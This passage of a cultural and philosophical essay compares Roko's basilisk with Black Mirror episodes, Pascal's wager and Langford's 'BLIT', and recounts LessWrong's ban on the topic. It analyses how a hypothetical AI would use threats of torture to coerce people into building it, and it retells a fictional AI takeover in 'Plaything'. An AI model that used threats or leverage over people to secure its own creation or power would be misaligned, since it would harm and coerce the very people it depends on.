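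This is ordinary deterrence and needs no unusual decision theory, because the announcement comes before the crime and can change what Joe does. It might not have stopped him, since he killed the man with a snow globe in a sudden rage, but it could stop someone who was planning a murder.

After the killing, punishing the copy can't bring the victim back, just as the basilisk's torture can't change who helped create it. But people considering murder in the future will notice whether the state carries out its threats, which gives it a reason to carry out the sentence even under causal decision theory. The basilisk lacks this reason because it only needs to be created once, so it has no later donors to influence.

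The state could also cheat by switching the copy off and saying that it was still running, since the public would see only an egg-shaped device on a shelf. The officer in the episode who offers to switch Joe's copy off is proposing the option that uses less electricity, which Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer. His colleague declines because he wants Joe to suffer, whether or not anyone hears about it.

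### Hell as a sentence and hell as a threat

Brooker has said that Joe's copy is "basically in a hell". Peters compares several *Black Mirror* episodes with Christian ideas about punishment, and her examples include two kinds of hell. In "White Bear" (2013), a woman who took part in a child's murder relives the same terrifying day again and again in front of paying visitors. Her captors erase her memory every night, so she cannot repent, and Peters concludes that the aim is retribution. In "Men Against Fire" (2016), a soldier discovers that an implant has been making his human victims look like monsters. His superiors use suffering as a threat, while he can still obey: he can have his memory wiped and return to duty, or relive his killings on a loop in a cell.

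Joe's hell is a punishment, like the one in "White Bear", while the basilisk's is a threat, like the soldier's, except that nobody delivers it. Believers have traditionally thought of hell as both a punishment that sinners deserve and a threat that keeps other people good. Roko's AI uses it only as a threat. It does not claim that people who kept their money deserve a billion years of torture, and it would have no motive to torture them if nobody responded to the threat.

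Many readers have compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer, because you give up little if God does not exist and gain an eternity in heaven if he does. Similarly, the basilisk argument is that a limited donation is worth making to avoid an enormous punishment. Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* asks whether it is just "Pascal's Wager for the Soylent set". Soylent is a meal-replacement drink popular with programmers.

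The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the comparison most closely. She announced her research in a blog post, *Don't Read This Post* (2016), and published it as *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). The argument interests her because it is so religious in form, yet it came from and disturbed a community that prided itself on its rationality and looked down on religion. She sets aside whether it is valid. She treats the community's expectations of a superintelligence with its own purposes as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religious ones in a secular setting.

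This is a persuasive description of the people involved, but the two arguments differ in important ways. Pascal's stakes are infinite, so any chance that God exists is supposed to be enough, but a billion years of torture is finite. At odds of one in a trillion, it amounts to an expected nine hours of torture, which is worth worrying about but not obviously worth one's entire disposable income. More importantly, belief in God has no effect on whether God exists, whereas the AI will exist only if people build it. They can escape the threat by refusing to build it, which is what Roko wanted them to do. Bensinger complains that websites describe the basilisk as a wager for extracting donations but don't cite anyone who used it that way.

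The best-known objection to Pascal's wager also applies to Roko's basilisk. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and a believer who picks the wrong religion may offend the god who actually exists. There are likewise many possible AIs, and some would make opposite demands. In 2025 The New York Times quoted the blogger Ziz LaSota, who had come to believe that a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world, which is the kind of effort that Roko's AI requires.

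The demands may not be equally likely, since an AI has an obvious interest in its own creation and few AIs would want people to have done nothing. But rival AIs could each want help for themselves and resent help given to their competitors. A donor who gave everything to one project would then be safe from the AI that project hoped to build, but an obvious target if another project finished first.

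## Why does the threat fall only on those who know of it?

### Why ignorance would protect people

A threat can change what people do only if they know about it or can work it out. Suppose again that the AI gains 100 from one person's help and loses 1 for each punishment. A thousand people have thought about the AI, and a million others have never heard of it. If the AI punished the million as well, it would lose another 1,000,000 and gain no more donations, because those people didn't know there was a threat. An AI that punishes only to create an incentive would leave them alone.

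For anyone who accepts the argument, learning about it creates the danger. Roko thought that taking it seriously could make things worse. In the extract that RationalWiki quotes, he imagines a donor who gives more to escape punishment, and remarks that the AI is then "even more likely to want to punish you". People who have thought about the AI are better at predicting it, so they are the people its threats could influence. Some commenters complained that reading his post had put them at greater risk.

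Annie Dillard tells a similar story about hell in *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974). A hunter asks a missionary priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had never known about God and sin. The priest says no, and the hunter asks why the priest told him, then.

In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky warned people not to think about distant blackmailers "in SUFFICIENT DETAIL", and he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. On his view, a casual reader is therefore as safe as someone who has never heard of the idea. Retellings usually assume that much less knowledge is enough, so that even reading a magazine article puts you in danger.

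Yudkowsky treated Roko's post as a potential information hazard, Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Instructions for making nerve gas are a hazard because a reader could use them to hurt other people. The basilisk would instead hurt the reader, because an AI would one day react to what the reader knew. The idea can also harm people by frightening them, even if it is false.

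### What the victims in the episodes knew

None of the tormentors in the three episodes picks victims for what they know. The police copy Joe because they want a confession, and Greta's copy exists because Greta ordered it. Daly copies people who annoy him at the office. Haynes wants Leigh because visitors will pay to see a condemned man electrocuted. Leigh knows that he will have a digital self, since he signs away the rights to it, but he could have protected himself by refusing.

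Most of these people would have been better off knowing more. Joe's copy probably wouldn't have confessed if he had realized he was inside a cookie. Nanette could have taken her coffee cup home if she had known that Daly would use the DNA on it to copy her, and Greta might have cancelled her order if she had imagined waking up as the copy. In Roko's argument, by contrast, the people in danger are those who know about the threat.

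If Roko was right, people became targets by reading his post. Someone who watches "White Christmas" learns about a cruel technology that doesn't exist, but nobody will treat them differently for having seen it.

Someone who knows the basilisk only as a torture story, perhaps from Statt's review, would be baffled that Roko's post was deleted, since deleting it would protect nobody if the AI tortured everyone. They would also miss the way out, which is to ignore the threat. Daly's crew cannot stop him by ignoring him, but a threat that works through people's predictions is pointless against people who would ignore it.

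### The post and the ban

In his post of 23 July 2010, Roko reported that the possibility of punishment had given one person "terrible nightmares". That person, who wished to remain anonymous, was at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organization, where Roko was an intern. The nightmares came before the post, so the idea was already circulating, and according to RationalWiki, people at the institute were actively discussing something like it that July.

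Yudkowsky, who said he did not usually talk like this, replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wanted the post removed because it could cause horrible nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who had thought about them in enough detail. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false.

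Yudkowsky also banned the topic for about five years. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a post disappeared, hoping to get harmful regulation passed and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. This was a real attempt at blackmail, and Yudkowsky followed his own advice by not giving in.

In a later explanation on Reddit, quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called his outburst foolish. He had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured "had promptly posted it to the public Internet". He says he never thought Roko's version was right, but he was afraid somebody might fix it. Since he thought knowing about the idea could not benefit anyone, he saw no reason to keep the post up.

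He was probably wrong about the benefits. People who are already frightened have a lot to gain from hearing the objections, and LessWrong was where they were most likely to find someone who could explain them. The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk said he did so because he was getting emails from LessWrong readers who knew the idea was silly but were obsessing over it and could not discuss it on the site.

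The ban also made the idea famous, which is often called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house led huge numbers of people to look at it. Rob Bensinger, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, criticizes the decision in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. He argues that if someone might have been able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and that otherwise years of silence were a poor way to teach people about handling dangerous information. A commenter under Bensinger's post fairly cautions against drawing general lessons from the episode, because nobody hears about censorship that works.

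### How many people believed it?

Many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's members believed the argument. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous RationalWiki editor described an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." In a July 2014 Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", David Auerbach claimed that "at least some of the LessWrong members" accepted every premise, and that for them the basilisk was "quite literally forbidden knowledge".

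Auerbach explained more clearly than most people who retell the story that the basilisk could threaten only people who knew and accepted the theories behind it and would give in, so most of his readers had nothing to fear. His account of the distress is less reliable. He wrote in Slate that Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them "to the point of breakdown", and a critic quoted by West Coast Stat Views still relies on that sentence. Roko had mentioned nightmares in one person. Yudkowsky's notice did refer to "some readers", but not to breakdowns.

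The same critic concedes that some people in the community reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks the story still shows how much power they expect a superintelligence to have. This criticism is stronger than Auerbach's because it holds even if no one believed the argument.

Bensinger published his correction in October 2015, after the ban had ended. He pointed out that almost anyone could post on LessWrong, so Roko's post did not show that other users agreed with him. Commenters promptly rejected its main points, but the ban then kept them from telling anyone. Auerbach had skipped the question of how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk.

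Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and forum regular, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that people who were so sure about who was affected didn't know anyone who was. Another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed in it, but that more avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. If that is right, the ban created some of the fear that Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. He was the forum's leading authority on superintelligence, so it was reasonable to take his alarm as a sign of danger.

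These are the impressions of people who knew the forum well, and Bensinger had an interest in defending it. But they fit the other evidence, since nobody has identified a group of believers.

There is better evidence that the idea upset people. Yudkowsky and RationalWiki both say that it did, though they disagree about almost everything else in the affair. Beth Singler's study *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* also refers to "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. When he came back briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas", and put the probability of harm at about one in 500.

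People can fear the basilisk without believing in it. The readers who wrote to RationalWiki's editor were fairly sure that nothing would happen to them, but they worried anyway. Auerbach repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk may be a "referendum on autism". A commenter under Bensinger's post, who seems to have known the person most upset by the basilisk, had the impression that that person was prone to anxiety and obsession but not autistic.

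The blogger Ziz LaSota feared torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that she was preoccupied with the basilisk. Al-Sibai, in *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, describes her as an extremist who sometimes moved in mainstream AI safety circles, and whose followers allegedly killed a US Border Patrol agent that year. The Times report is good evidence that the idea can take hold of someone, but it does not show that the basilisk led to any violence. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, blamed the broader belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody, which she said already takes people part of the way towards a doomsday cult.

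### The basilisk in "Plaything"

"Plaything", which Netflix released on 10 April 2025, is the *Black Mirror* episode that mentions a basilisk. In 1994 a programmer called Colin Ritman (Will Poulter) shows a games journalist, Cameron Walker, a game full of creatures called Thronglets, which Ritman says are the first digital life forms that can feel. Cameron steals a copy. Ritman later has a breakdown and wipes the code from his company's computers, and Cameron's editor tells Cameron that Ritman was ranting about a "basilisk" when he did it.

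Ed Power of The Telegraph took this as an allusion to Roko. Brooker doesn't mention Roko or the basilisk in the interview that Hatchett (2025) draws on in *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'*. He names The Sims and the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s, as inspirations.

Power's reading has good support. Most viewers who associate the word with AI know it from Roko. Ritman also tries to make sure that nobody builds the thing, as Roko recommended, but he fails because someone already has a copy, which is also why Yudkowsky's deletion failed.

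Cameron then does what the basilisk would want. He spends the next forty years collecting hardware to make the Thronglets more powerful, and operates on himself so that they can live in his brain. In 2034 he lets the police arrest him and draws a symbol for the camera in the interview room. The symbol contains code that gives the Thronglets control of the state's central computer, which they use to broadcast a signal that makes people all over the city collapse.

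But Cameron isn't afraid of the Thronglets. He loves them, and when a drug dealer called Lump tortures and kills many of them for fun, Cameron strangles him. He then dedicates himself to the survivors to convince them he means well. They never threaten to punish him if he stops, and they have no plan to hurt those who didn't help. The signal affects everybody, including people who have never heard of a Thronglet.

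The ending does share one idea with Roko's post, that an AI might mean well and still do something terrible. Cameron says that the Thronglets will merge with human minds and end conflict. Lewis Gribben, who plays him as a young man, thinks Cameron has "enslaved everyone to be peaceful". Brooker wanted viewers to be less sure whether the outcome was good or bad.

The signal is much closer to "BLIT", a 1988 short story by the British writer David Langford. A terrorist called Robbo sprays an image known as the Parrot on walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood. Anyone who sees it dies, because it makes the brain crash like a computer program given data it cannot handle. Robbo wears goggles that distort his view. When the police arrest him, four officers look at his stencil and die.

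Langford's image needs no blackmailer, and it would have killed the officers whatever they thought of the stencil. Roko's AI, by contrast, is supposed to work entirely through what people expect it to do. Robbo's own death is more like what happened to the frightened readers on LessWrong. Alone in a cell, he can't stop himself from piecing the image together from the fragments he has seen through his goggles, and he dies from picturing it.

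Roko's basilisk gets its name from this story. A user called jimrandomh pointed out the similarity in a comment on the original post, and another user, cousin_it, coined the name in early 2011. Until then people had mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". Yudkowsky also had Langford in mind when he defended deleting the post. In the story, the villains paint basilisks on walls and the heroes try to erase them, and Yudkowsky thought Roko had acted like the villains.

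Ritman could therefore mean Langford's kind of basilisk. He has his breakdown in 1994, six years after "BLIT" and sixteen years before Roko's post. Brooker wrote the episode long after both and may have been thinking of either.
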